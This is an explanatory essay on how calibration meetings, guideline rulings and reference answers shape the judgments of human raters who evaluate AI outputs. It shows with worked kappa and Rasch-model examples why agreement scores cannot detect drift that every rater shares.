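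When people exchange reasons as well as numbers, the average can also improve. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked an audience of 5,180 in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Everyone then answered all eight alone again. The average of four group answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first answers. On the four questions the groups had not discussed, a second attempt improved the crowd's average by less than 3%, so more time to think does not explain the gain. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants said they had mainly shared arguments and reasoned together.

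The discussions made people more alike within their groups, as calibration meetings do, but they also made the groups differ more from one another. That made the crowd's average more accurate. Averaging the answers of people from different groups, instead of people who had talked together, reduced the error by a further 26%. A labeling company could gain in the same way by running ten separate discussions and averaging the results. If it then made all ten groups adopt one ruling, it would gain consistency but lose that benefit.

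*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, an analysis of applications for European research funding, cites earlier studies in which grant panel discussion reduced disagreement among reviewers but did not make the final score more reliable. One plausible reason is that another panel would have agreed just as firmly on a different score. Some studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* also estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

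Whether influence helps a crowd also depends on the crowd's first guesses. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 people in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*. They concluded that the effect of the network through which people influence each other depends on how those guesses are distributed. The worst case is a crowd whose members are already biased in the same direction. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* notes that influence in a biased crowd can create an impression of agreement on a value far from the truth. Raters who have all picked up the same habit before a meeting would be such a crowd.

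### People judging AI arguments

An experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to the work of AI raters. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people without specialist knowledge to decide which of two statements about a scientific or technological development was true. Participants first answered alone, then answered again after reading a debate in which two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement. In one part of the study, groups of two to four then discussed the case for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator, and each person gave a final answer.

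Reading the debate raised these participants' accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%, although the gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Their accuracy was 62.2% after the discussion. People who discussed the case with two AI models instead of other people were slightly more accurate afterwards (57.1% against 54.3%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

The researchers also calculated what small groups would have decided by voting after the debate, without talking. A simple majority was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote that gave more weight to confident people was right 65.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues report that voting produced the largest gains of any method, but they measure gains from before the debate, and the voting groups started lower, at 43% and 46%. Their final accuracy was only slightly higher than that of people who had discussed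 the case. It is safer to conclude that a short discussion added nothing to what participants had already learned from reading the debate. Paid raters with guidelines and months of shared practice might gain more from talking, or might have less left to learn.

Panels of AI judges were less accurate when they had to agree. Each panel had three copies of one model, with some copies told to start from a true belief about the topic and others from a false one. Requiring consensus cut accuracy from 49% to 44%. Most of the loss came from panels in which two of the three copies had started from the true belief, where accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Outnumbered copies changed their answers 54% of the time, against 5% for copies in the majority. Human raters are not copies of one model, and telling a model to hold a belief only crudely imitates having one. Still, panels that could end in disagreement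 lost almost no accuracy, which suggests that requiring a unanimous verdict can do harm that open discussion does not. Seven-member panels with different models and personas improved after discussion, from 58% to 64%, although the design does not separate the effect of varied models from that of varied personas.

### Which disagreements a discussion can settle

Discussion has improved accuracy most on tasks where one person can show another that an answer is correct. In *Cicero* (2018), crowd workers argued over several turns about a word-association puzzle, and individual accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. A worker who had spotted the link between two words could point it out, and the others could see it for themselves.

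Discussing labeling disputes has more mixed effects. In *CRoW* (2023), a test of common-sense reasoning, people who disagreed about an item discussed it and agreed on a final label. They had most often disagreed because one of them lacked subtle factual knowledge or because the item was ambiguous. Discussion works well for missing knowledge if someone in the room has it. If the item is ambiguous, the raters can agree on a convention, which will make their later verdicts more alike. Those verdicts can't be called more accurate without a further reason to think the convention is right.

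*Judgment Sieve* (2023) measures ambiguity and disagreement separately and sends a case to discussion when disagreement is the main source of uncertainty. Participants explain the criteria they used and then write a guideline for similar cases, instead of only settling the current one. This uses the raters' time well, but the guideline is only as sound as the criteria the group adopted.

Convergence makes judgments more accurate when the question has a knowable answer and a rater who has it can show the others why they are wrong. For example, a rater who checked the log can quickly show that an AI agent never sent its email. If raters instead converge on a reference answer, the gain in accuracy depends on who set that answer and whether anyone independent has checked it. In a dispute about whether a chatbot's reply is too blunt, there is usually no knowable answer and no rater who can show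 that the others are wrong. Settling the dispute can still be worthwhile, because users and developers may need one consistent rule, but the raters' agreement is not evidence that they chose the better rule.

Shared errors are the hardest for meetings to correct, because an error that everyone makes produces no disagreement to discuss. If three raters have all come to prefer the same polished style, they will give work in that style the same high score before the meeting, and the group will not discuss it. Only an outside check or a rater who does not share the preference can reveal the error.

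## How rulings become guidelines and reach raters who were not there

A calibration meeting directly changes only the judgment of the people in it. For their decisions to reach other raters, the company has to write them down and enforce them. For example, if four people settle on an interpretation in a meeting, it can become the rule for 300 raters.

### One ruling, from dispute to hiring test

A user asks a chatbot whether a mole on her arm could be cancerous. The answer describes the warning signs correctly and confidently but cites no source. The guidelines require health answers to be "well supported" but don't explain what that means. Two raters accept the answer and two reject it. The four then meet and agree to accept it because its facts are correct and easy to check. At this point the ruling covers one answer, and all four raters know the reason for it.

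The project lead then adds a clause to the guidelines, telling raters to accept a health answer without sources if its facts are correct and clearly explained. The mole answer becomes the worked example. The clause also covers drug doses and chest pain, which nobody discussed. The lead has left out the condition that the facts were easy to check, perhaps because it seemed obvious. The four raters who were at the meeting may remember that condition, but other raters can't learn it from the guidelines.

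The other 296 raters receive a notice of the conclusion. It leaves out the losing side's objection that a worried reader can't tell a correct answer without sources from an incorrect one. A rater who would have raised the same objection sees only a rule to follow.

Next, the lead changes the reference answers for the mole case and a few like it from "reject" to "accept". A rater who chooses "reject" in one of these cases now loses points, however good her reasons. The change also makes raters' scores from before and after it hard to compare.

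Finally, the cases become part of the hiring test. Suppose the test has 20 cases, three of which depend on the ruling, and the pass mark is 80%, as in *SafeTutors*. A candidate who agrees with the ruling and makes two unrelated mistakes scores 90% and passes. One who makes the same two mistakes but disagrees with the ruling scores 75% and fails. As staff turn over, this selection fills the pool with people who agree with the ruling or are willing to apply it, and fewer remain who might reopen the question.

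Early raters can influence later ones even when a project wants independent views. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), the researchers expected people to disagree about ambiguous video and wanted each to use personal criteria for what counts as anomalous. But they ran the task in groups, starting with the most confident people, and updated the guide after each group. The less confident people therefore used a guide revised after the team had seen how the confident ones did, though the updates may only have cleared up confusing wording.

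### Rulings as precedents

A ruling of this kind resembles a legal precedent. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) compare raters to judges, because both apply broad principles to cases nobody foresaw and must decide which principle gives way when two conflict. In one of their examples, a user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One rater may put accuracy first, another referral to experts and a third reassurance, so each may prefer a different reply without breaking a rule.

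The researchers examined two public collections of human preferences about AI answers and concluded that raters had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily. This supports rulings, since a clause about unsourced health answers leaves less to individual taste. But the researchers also note that legal precedents develop gradually, case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, while a choice built into a model can immediately affect millions of conversations. Judges also usually publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal, but the 296 raters in the example received no reasons and had no way to object.

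### Guidelines that ask for a view and guidelines that impose one

Whether 300 people should judge the way four people do depends on how their judgments will be used. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguished two kinds of labeling project. In a descriptive project, raters give their own views, as in a survey. In a prescriptive project, they all apply one view, set out in the guidelines. Someone studying what people consider hateful needs a descriptive project, while a social media company enforcing a content policy needs a prescriptive one.

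A prescriptive project aims for homogenized judgment, so disagreement means that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. A calibration meeting is a sensible way to find out which. In a descriptive project, disagreement is part of the result. If ten raters find a post hateful and ten do not, the researcher wants to record that split, and a meeting that brings all twenty to one verdict erases it. Röttger and colleagues add that agreement scores in such a project can at best measure how subjective the task is, not the quality of the data.

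They also randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and answered whether a post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but received only a short definition. Fleiss' kappa, shown in the table, measures agreement among more than two raters.

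| What raters received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The design included no calibration meeting, so a detailed text can lead strangers to judge alike without discussion. Raters given the short definition agreed no more than raters asked for their personal opinions, and disagreement arose over much the same posts in both groups. Rulings supply the kind of detail that a short definition lacks. As with meetings, high agreement does not mean that the view of hate speech in the guidelines is right. Röttger and colleagues say written guidelines have the advantage that outsiders can read and challenge the chosen view. They also warn that whoever chooses it may disregard minority views if marginalized people have no part in writing the guidelines.

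Much of the data used to train chatbots neither captures a range of views well nor applies one view consistently. A rater asked which of two answers is better, with few instructions, is partly giving an opinion and partly guessing what the company wants. Röttger and colleagues had already called datasets that do neither an undesirable middle ground.

Recent work on preference data gives reasons both to want raters to agree and to publish their individual verdicts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially when the preference data followed clear labeling rules. When the data mixed pairs that reflected opposite preferences, the models tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as whether an answer was in plain text. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) compares building a preference dataset to conducting a survey and argues for publishing each rater's verdicts.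 HelpSteer2, a public dataset, at first contained only the average scores of five raters, and its makers later released the individual scores. Individual verdicts are less informative if the raters have already settled on a common reading, because five matching scores may then reflect a single decision.

### What an example teaches besides the rule

A worked example can teach raters things its writer never intended. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 sets of test questions for language models that crowd workers had written after reading instructions with a handful of examples. For each set, the researchers found the most common wording pattern in the examples and looked for it in the workers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in about 73% of the examples and about 61% of the questions.

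In one set about how long events last, every example used "how long", and so did 87.6% of the questions workers wrote, although the same thing can be asked in other ways. In another, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the workers' questions. For two of the tasks, the dominant pattern was much rarer in versions without examples, so the wording probably didn't come from the subject matter alone.

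Models trained only on questions with the dominant wording usually did worse on the other questions. Even after training on all the questions, the smaller models scored about 7% higher on those with that wording, and the larger ones about 3% higher. A test made up mostly of the instruction writer's favorite phrasing therefore overstated most models' ability.

These workers wrote questions and did not judge answers, so the figures can't be applied to raters. Raters could similarly learn from the mole example to reward its length or calm tone as well as its accuracy. Examples can affect judging too, as with the English examiners whose strictness depended on which sample essays they received. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random selection from a large pool of examples. This suits a task that calls for variety, but raters who must apply one rule might learn different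 versions of it.

More recent research deals with preferences directly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare short clips of a vehicle in a simple game. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training on human preferences described in the first section.) The vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. A viewer can prefer the clip that earns more points or the one that shows better driving decisions. These can be different clips, because a vehicle that drives well toward a distant goal may have earned little by the time its clip ends.

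Training people to judge in one of these ways brought their preferences close to it. Changing only the question's wording also had an effect, but it was statistically significant only in some settings. In a follow-up, people who had learned one way of judging did not apply it in a new domain, perhaps because the procedure was too tiring. The researchers consider such influence useful because the training algorithm assumes that people compare clips in a particular way. They stress that they want to change how people express their values, not the values themselves, but instructions can evidently affect which of two clips a person chooses. The study covers sequences of decisions, and the researchers note that the difference between these ways of judging mostly disappears when a chatbot gives a single answer.

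### Rules that nobody wrote down

Some of what raters learn together never reaches the guidelines. In *Codeertraining* ("Coder training"), Bernts and Hak (1993) analyzed conversations between a researcher and two coders, people who sort answers to open-ended survey questions into categories. They found that part of the coders' agreement came from practical rules that they picked up during training and that were not in the instructions. Better agreement after training is usually attributed to a better understanding of the written scheme, but Bernts and Hak warned that this apparent success might be an artifact produced by the training itself.

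Suppose a survey asks people how they stay healthy, and one replies, "I eat well and try not to worry." Coders must choose one category, but both "diet" and "stress" fit. If the researcher nods when one coder says "diet", both coders may start coding whatever a reply mentions first. They will then agree on hundreds of later replies, and readers of the manual will assume the categories are clear. The published evidence is five passages from conversations among three people, so it shows how such rules can arise but not how common they are.

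Klie and colleagues call a labeling process reproducible if different raters can deliver the same results from the same project documentation. Unwritten rules make a process less reproducible. A new team with the same manual would have no reason to code the first thing mentioned, so its results could differ from the old team's even if everybody followed the instructions. Informal notes, like those at Salesforce, create the same problem. When raters leave, their habits go with them, and the company may blame the newcomers for inaccuracy when they are following the manual more literally than their predecessors did.

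Unwritten rules also leave no record of when they changed. If a team gradually becomes more tolerant of a certain style of answer, the manual stays the same, so nobody checking its revisions would notice the shift.

### Google's raters and the changing rules

In other projects the written rules change so often that raters struggle to keep up. The Guardian article quoted earlier, reprinted in Casilli's (2025) *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, draws on interviews with ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. One rater said the guidelines changed too fast to enforce consistently.

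According to the Guardian, Google told contractors in December 2024 that raters could no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the knowledge for the rest. Rachael Sawyer, who had rated Google's AI since March 2024, said that some answers that were unacceptable one year became "perfectly permissible" the next. Before February 2025, she said, the model could not use racial slurs at all, but afterwards it could repeat one that the user had written. The newspaper also saw a GlobalLogic document from April 2025 under which repeating a user's hate speech or sexually explicit material was not a safety violation, as long as the model had not generated it.

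Google said its AI policies on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added a clause to its policy on prohibited uses that allowed exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, as in art or education. The Guardian wrote that the clause appeared to codify the distinction between generating hate speech and repeating it, and that raters might not have known the context. The document supports Sawyer's description of the 2025 rule, but the claim that the rules changed too fast for consistency comes from one anonymous worker. Google also said ratings help it measure how well its systems work and do not directly affect its models.

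Frequent guideline changes make raters hard to assess. Suppose that in January a rater rejects an answer that repeats a slur, and in May she accepts a similar one because she has read the new guidelines. Her colleague missed the update and still rejects such answers. She has followed instructions throughout, but her verdicts have changed, and her colleague now looks too strict for judging as he did in January.

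### Telling a new rule from a changed rater

A verdict that changes because the guidelines changed is not drift, since the rater is still applying the guidelines in force. Verdicts can also change because of experience. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled attempts at social influence before and after a period of annotation work. Experts marked an average of 2.28 consequences at first and 3.27 afterwards, while non-experts barely changed (2.45 and 2.51). The experts may well have become better at spotting consequences, but pooling the two rounds would mix two standards.

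To tell whether ratings changed because of a new rule or because a rater's judgment changed, a company needs a record of every revision to its guidelines. The table shows what that record might contain for the mole ruling.

| What to record | Invented entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 14, replacing 13 | Each verdict can be checked against the rules its rater was using |
| Date | In force from March 3 | Earlier rejections do not count as errors |
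| Reason | Four raters split evenly on an unsourced health answer and agreed to accept it | Others can judge whether the change was justified |
| Cases affected | 8 of the 100 answers in a fixed test set | Changes in the other 92 need a different explanation |

Suppose a rater judges the same 100 answers in January and June, and a new rule introduced in between makes eight of them acceptable. She accepts 60 in January and 70 in June. If she rejected all eight in January and accepts them in June, the rule explains eight of the ten extra acceptances. But if she still rejects those eight and all ten come from the other 92, she has not applied the rule, and her own standard has changed considerably. The total is the same in both cases, so the company can tell them apart only if somebody listed the affected answers.

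A rater may also start following a notice before or after the date on it. Storing the guideline version with each verdict helps only if the rater has read that version.

*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guidelines they relied on for every case. Raters in most projects do not do this, so if the mole clause turned out to be a mistake, the company would have no record of which verdicts depended on it and would have to search for them or relabel everything. Written justifications are a partial substitute. Under the guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), raters explain each answer's helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words and add a short reason for preferring one answer. These explanations take time to write and may not match how raters actually decided, but a reviewer could search them for mentions of sources.

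Outsiders seldom get enough information to make these distinctions. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 research papers. On a test set, the model matched the agreed human labels about as closely as the human labelers matched one another. Reporting has improved since 2018, but papers often leave out how raters were trained, how well they agreed and how disagreements were resolved, especially when the raters were evaluating models. Companies may keep better private records.

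The reason for a revision is probably the easiest item to leave out, and it matters most when the raters' own standard has changed. A developer may decide that health answers no longer need sources because the chatbot now shows them in a separate panel. Or a lead may notice that most raters already accept answers without sources and rewrite the clause to match. The two revisions could have identical wording, and accepting an answer without sources would follow the guidelines in both cases. But in the second case, the company has turned a drift in its raters' standard into official policy, and without a recorded reason the revision looks like any other.

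## Why agreement scores cannot detect a shift that every rater shares

If a company rewrites its guidelines to match what its raters already accept, its agreement scores will give little warning of a shared shift, because they compare raters with one another. If one rater drifts, her ratings move away from her colleagues' and the scores change, but if all the raters drift together, the differences between their ratings stay the same. More elaborate statistics that estimate how strict each rater is have the same limit, unless something outside the raters stays fixed.

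### The same kappa before and after a shift

Two raters who judged by flipping coins would agree on about half the cases, so the raw share of matching verdicts overstates how far two people really judge alike. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p₀ be the share of cases on which two raters agree, and pₑ the share on which they would agree if each gave verdicts at random but accepted as many cases as before. Then

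κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reading, that a value above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong.

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 answers. Each accepts 40, and they agree on 90. By chance they would both accept 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the answers and both reject 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so chance agreement (pₑ) is 0.52 and kappa is 0.38 / 0.48 = 0.79. A year later, each accepts 60 of the same 100 answers, and they again agree on 90. Chance agreement is still 52% (36% plus 16%), and kappa is still 0.79.

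| | Both accept | Only A accepts | Only B accepts | Both reject | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 35 | 5 | 5 | 55 | 0.79 |
| A year later | 55 | 5 | 5 | 35 | 0.79 |

Each rater now accepts half as many answers again, and a manager who looked only at kappa would conclude that nothing had happened.

The two values match exactly because 40 and 60 are equally far from 50. Other shared shifts do change kappa, but misleadingly. If both raters went from accepting 40 answers to accepting 90, and still agreed on 90 of the 100, kappa would fall to 0.44, because people who accept nearly everything often agree by chance. Their manager might schedule more calibration meetings even though the raters disagreed no more often than before. If they went from accepting 10 answers to accepting 50, still agreeing on 90, kappa would rise from 0.44 to 0.80, and the raters would seem to have improved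 when they had become much less strict.

This sensitivity to lopsided verdicts shows up in real data. For *BAIT* (2026), two people marked which of several psychological biases 50 news articles might trigger in a reader. On the bandwagon effect, they agreed about 45 articles, yet kappa was only 0.23, because one person had found the effect in just three articles and the other in four. The same sensitivity explains why kappa slipped after a meeting in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* even though raw agreement rose. The published figures imply that chance agreement had risen from about 49% to about 63%.

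### A rater's standard in three parts

We can write the standard of rater i at time t as a sum:

Sᵢ(t) = S₀ + D(t) + dᵢ(t)

Here S₀ is the pool's average standard at the start, D is the pool's drift since then, and dᵢ is the rater's deviation from the current average. In the invented example from the first section, rater D accepted 90 in June, when nobody had held a meeting. That is the starting average of 60, plus a pool drift of 5, plus rater D's deviation of 25. Rater A accepted 50 both times, but A's deviation went from −10 to −15, so A seems to have grown stricter despite not changing.

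For any two raters, the difference between their standards is

Sᵢ − Sⱼ = dᵢ − dⱼ

because S₀ and D cancel. To get from standards to verdicts, imagine that raters would all rank the answers in the same order, from best to worst, and differ only in where they draw the line. A rater who accepts 60 of 100 answers and one who accepts 65 then disagree on the five answers between their lines. If both become more lenient by 20, they disagree on five other answers. Real raters also rank answers differently, which explains all ten disagreements in the kappa example, since both raters accepted the same number. That kind of disagreement doesn't reveal where the raters draw the line either.

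Agreement scores are still useful for finding individual differences. In *BAIT*, one person thought 24 articles might trigger negativity bias and the other thought 11 might, which the researchers attributed to different thresholds. The comparison doesn't show which number, if either, is right, and it would have come out much the same even if both people had been stricter the year before.

### Models that estimate each rater's severity

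Testing organizations often go further than agreement scores and estimate how severe each rater is. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which treats a score as the joint result of several "facets", such as the quality of the work, the difficulty of the question and the severity of the rater, and places them all on one scale. With a single question and two possible verdicts, it reduces to

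log(P / (1 − P)) = quality − severity

where P is the probability that this rater accepts this answer. If raters' workloads overlap, the model can tell a harsh rater from one who happened to get weak answers, which a simple acceptance rate can't.

Eckes and Jin (2021) describe a severe rater as one whose scores are consistently lower than those of a group of raters or than benchmark ratings. If all the raters shift together, the change can show up only in a comparison with the benchmark, and only if nobody has changed the benchmark.

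The data can't determine where zero falls on the scale for quality and severity. If we add 1 to the quality of every answer and 1 to the severity of every rater, all the differences stay the same, and so do all the predicted probabilities. The analyst therefore has to set zero by convention. *DRIVE-T* (2025), a paper on testing how well people read charts, set the average severity of its raters to zero, as many analyses do. This does no harm when the aim is to compare raters in one period.

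Setting the average severity to zero in each period can hide a shift that every rater shares. Suppose that in January an AI system's answers have a quality of 1.0 and the average severity is 0, so raters accept 73% of them. In June the answers are just as good, but every rater has become more lenient by 0.5, so they accept 82%. An analyst who sets the average severity to zero in both months will wrongly conclude that the raters haven't changed and that quality has risen to 1.5.

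Rating the same cases again solves the problem. If raters score 50 of the January answers again in June, the quality of those answers is still 1.0 because their text has not changed. A rise in their acceptance rate from 73% to 82% must therefore come from the raters, and the analyst can estimate June's severity at −0.5.

Exam data often lack such a link. In *Marker effects and examination reliability*, Baird, Hayes and colleagues (2013) analyzed three years of British school exams in geography and psychology. They fitted the Rasch model to each year separately, because no question appeared in more than one year and a student who sat the exam twice might have learned something in between. They also couldn't assume that markers had kept the same standard, since that was one of the things they were testing. The manual for their software warns that with unconnected data the program reports "one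 of the infinite number of different possible solutions", all equally likely.

Newer models allow a rater's severity to change over time. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), for example, lets the quality of one piece of work affect how severely a rater judges the next. It tracks individual raters more closely than simpler versions do, but it still fixes its scale by setting averages to zero, so it needs an outside link just as much as they do to detect a shift that every rater shares.

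### An AI interviewer that may have improved

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, encountered this limit while studying an AI agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on qualities such as pacing, delays and sound. One reviewer worked throughout, and a second, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. This gap hid the agent's improvement. Raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, compared with about 0.10 after the researchers adjusted for who did the scoring.

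This is a strong argument for estimating severity, but the adjustment assumes that the reviewers' standards didn't move together. The gap between the two stayed between 0.53 and 0.90 in all nine batches that both scored, with no trend. This suggests that neither reviewer drifted alone, but a shared drift would have produced the same steady gap. Using only the first reviewer's scores gave a slightly larger improvement, 0.12 a month, but she may have drifted too. If both reviewers had become more lenient by a tenth of a standard deviation a month, the agent might not have improved at all.

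Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that a drift shared by all reviewers would be "indistinguishable from movement in the agent". They consider it unlikely, since neither the rubric nor the main reviewers changed. Their better evidence that the agent improved comes from outside the reviewers. Support tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical problems, and the scores improved mainly in areas where engineers had worked on the agent. The mix of job applicants also changed over the summer, so the tickets are better evidence of the trend's direction than of its size.

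### Five raters over twenty months

An invented example shows how much drift can build up and how meetings affect the evidence for it. Five raters start with the same standard and accept 50 of a fixed set of 100 answers. Each month, each rater's standard moves up or down by a random step with a standard deviation of 6 points, so about two-thirds of the steps are smaller than 6 points. The steps are independent of one another, and nothing pulls a rater back toward the original standard.

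Independent steps partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. After 20 months, each rater's total movement has a standard deviation of 6 × √20, or about 27 points. The average of the five raters moves less, because some go up while others go down. Its standard deviation is 27 / √5, or about 12 points, and the raters spread around it with a standard deviation of about 24 points. In any particular run, the pool might drift by 3 points or by 25, in either direction.

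If the five raters meet at the end of every month and all adopt their average, the meetings don't change that average, so the pool follows the same path as it would without them. It still drifts by about 12 points, but the spread after each meeting is zero.

If one rater has a weight of 0.6 in the monthly decision and the other four have 0.1 each, less of the random movement cancels than with equal weights. The typical drift is then 6 × √20 × √(0.6² + 4 × 0.1²), or about 17 points.

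| Arrangement | Typical drift of the pool | Spread around the pool average |
|---|---|---|
| No meetings | 12 | 24 |
| Monthly meeting, equal weights | 12 | 0 |
| Monthly meeting, one rater has weight 0.6 | 17 | 0 |
| Monthly meeting, one rater decides | 27 | 0 |

Equal-weight meetings hide pool drift in this example but do not create it. Without meetings, a supervisor who finds that five formerly identical raters have spread 24 points around their average knows that standards have been moving. She can't tell the direction, but she can estimate how far the pool has drifted, because the average of five independent raters typically drifts half as far as their spread. With monthly meetings, the raters arrive at each meeting only about 5 points apart and leave with no gap. The supervisor can still combine the evidence from each month if the company keeps the scores that raters gave before each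 meeting, but not if it keeps only the agreed verdicts.

### What changes when the assumptions do

The raters' monthly steps may not be independent. If all five raters share half of the variance in each step, the pool typically drifts by about 21 points, and without meetings the raters spread only 17 points around the average. A supervisor who relied on the spread would badly underestimate the drift. If the raters share the whole step, as they might when they all work with the same AI system, the pool drifts by 27 points and the spread is zero, even without meetings.

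Larger pools drift less if the raters are independent. The average of 300 independent raters would typically drift by only 1.5 points in 20 months. But 300 people can't easily agree on a reading together, and if five leads choose it and everyone else follows, the drift is 12 points again. If the 300 instead meet separately in 60 groups of five, each group drifts by about 12 points while its members agree perfectly, but the groups drift in different directions, so the overall average stays within a point or two of where it began. A company could then detect the drift by comparing groups.

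Meetings also rarely bring people into complete agreement, as the Salesforce raters showed. If each rater moves only halfway to the average each month, the pool still drifts by 12 points, and the spread after each meeting settles at about 3. The drift is therefore nearly as hard to detect as it would be if the raters agreed completely after each meeting.

The most doubtful assumption is that nothing pulls raters back. The evidence on this is mixed, and all of it comes from exams and similar assessments. *Marking consistency over time*, by Pinot de Moira, Massey and colleagues, cites a ten-year study in which most judges kept much the same level of leniency despite retraining. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the raters of a national English exam from 2002 to 2014 and found that individual raters were not stable, so their standard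 at the next exam was difficult but not impossible to predict. Baird and colleagues studied psychology markers, nine of whom worked in both 2009 and 2010. The correlation between the nine markers' severity in the two years was zero, or 0.69 without one unusual marker, so the sample is too small to tell us much.

Such studies mostly compare raters with one another, so stable results don't rule out a drift of the whole group. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* did look at the effect on students' results, and estimated that the cumulative drift changed scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long. Measurement Inc. is a scoring company reporting on its own research, but the study appeared in a journal. Steps of 6 points a month are probably far larger than a well-run exam would see. Raters of AI outputs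 could drift in larger steps, because their guidelines change more often and the material they judge changes too.

If each rater moves a tenth of the way back to their original standard every month, the pool typically drifts by about 6 points instead of 12, with or without equal-weight meetings. But this holds only while raters remember the original standard. After several meetings, they may treat the latest agreed reading as the standard and return to that instead. The typical drift is then 12 points again. In this case the meetings do add to the drift, because they replace the memory that was limiting it.

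A consistent bias is worse than a random one because it doesn't cancel out. If each monthly meeting settles on a reading half a point more lenient than the raters' average, perhaps because the lenient raters argue better, the meetings alone raise scores by 10 points in 20 months.

### The rater who did not move

Suppose a pool of raters used to accept 60 of 100 fixed cases and now accepts 75, while one rater still accepts the original 60. Her agreement with the others has fallen, and a severity model will rank her as the strictest in the group, even though only her verdicts could reveal that the others have become more lenient.

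If the company rewrites its reference answers to follow the consensus, her record gets worse while everyone else's recovers:

| Share of verdicts matching the reference answers | Original reference answers | Rewritten reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who kept the old standard | 100% | 85% |
| Everyone else | 85% | 100% |

The table assumes that the old and new standards differ on only 15 cases. Each column is internally consistent, and nothing in the second suggests that it measures a different standard from the first. A company that tracks accuracy over time will see most raters' scores dip briefly and then recover fully, which looks like successful retraining.

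Disagreement can also come from a newcomer. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced people agreed exactly on 62% of items when judging whether texts contained stigma. In the next round, which included a newcomer, exact agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, and the two returning members found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. These figures don't show who was right. The newcomer may have seen stigma where there was none, or the others may have grown used to the language.

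Klie and colleagues found that most of the datasets they surveyed used majority vote to settle disagreements. If only one rater kept the old standard, the others would outvote her whenever they disagreed, so the final labels would leave out her dissenting verdicts.

Comparing raters with a separate team is a better check, but it also has limits. *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of whether AI judges favor their own answers, used 210 examples labeled by a more experienced team as a gold set. The regular raters matched those labels 91% of the time on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the raters understood the guidelines about as well as the experts did. That is a fair reading at one moment, but if both teams attended the same meetings and received the same updates over several years, their standards could shift together while the figure stayed at 91%.

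The project also removed raters who repeatedly failed attention checks and had others redo their work, which makes sense for careless raters. But if a company applied the same policy to raters who didn't match rewritten reference answers, it would dismiss those who had kept the old standard and replace their verdicts.

### Krippendorff's rule

Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on content analysis, argues that agreement is evidence of reliability only when coders work independently. His *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide to measuring agreement with a text-analysis program, requires coders to work from identical written instructions "and only these", without communicating about their task. He writes that agreement is "deceptively higher" when coders discuss how to interpret the instructions, settle doubts by consensus, or receive thorough training that nobody documents.

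His reason is that agreement is supposed to show whether other people with the same instructions would get the same result, which he calls replicability. High agreement after a discussion shows only that these particular people have reached an understanding. *BAIT* follows the rule by measuring agreement before its two raters settled their differences, so that the figures reflect how hard the task is. A company breaks the rule if it calculates kappa from labels its raters agreed on in a meeting.

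Krippendorff's rule requires more than scoring alone. Raters who met on Monday and score separately on Thursday aren't conferring, but they are no longer working only from the written instructions. To follow the rule fully, a company would have to give the guidelines to people who had never attended a meeting and see whether they reached the same verdicts. Their verdicts would expose a drift in the old team's unwritten habits.

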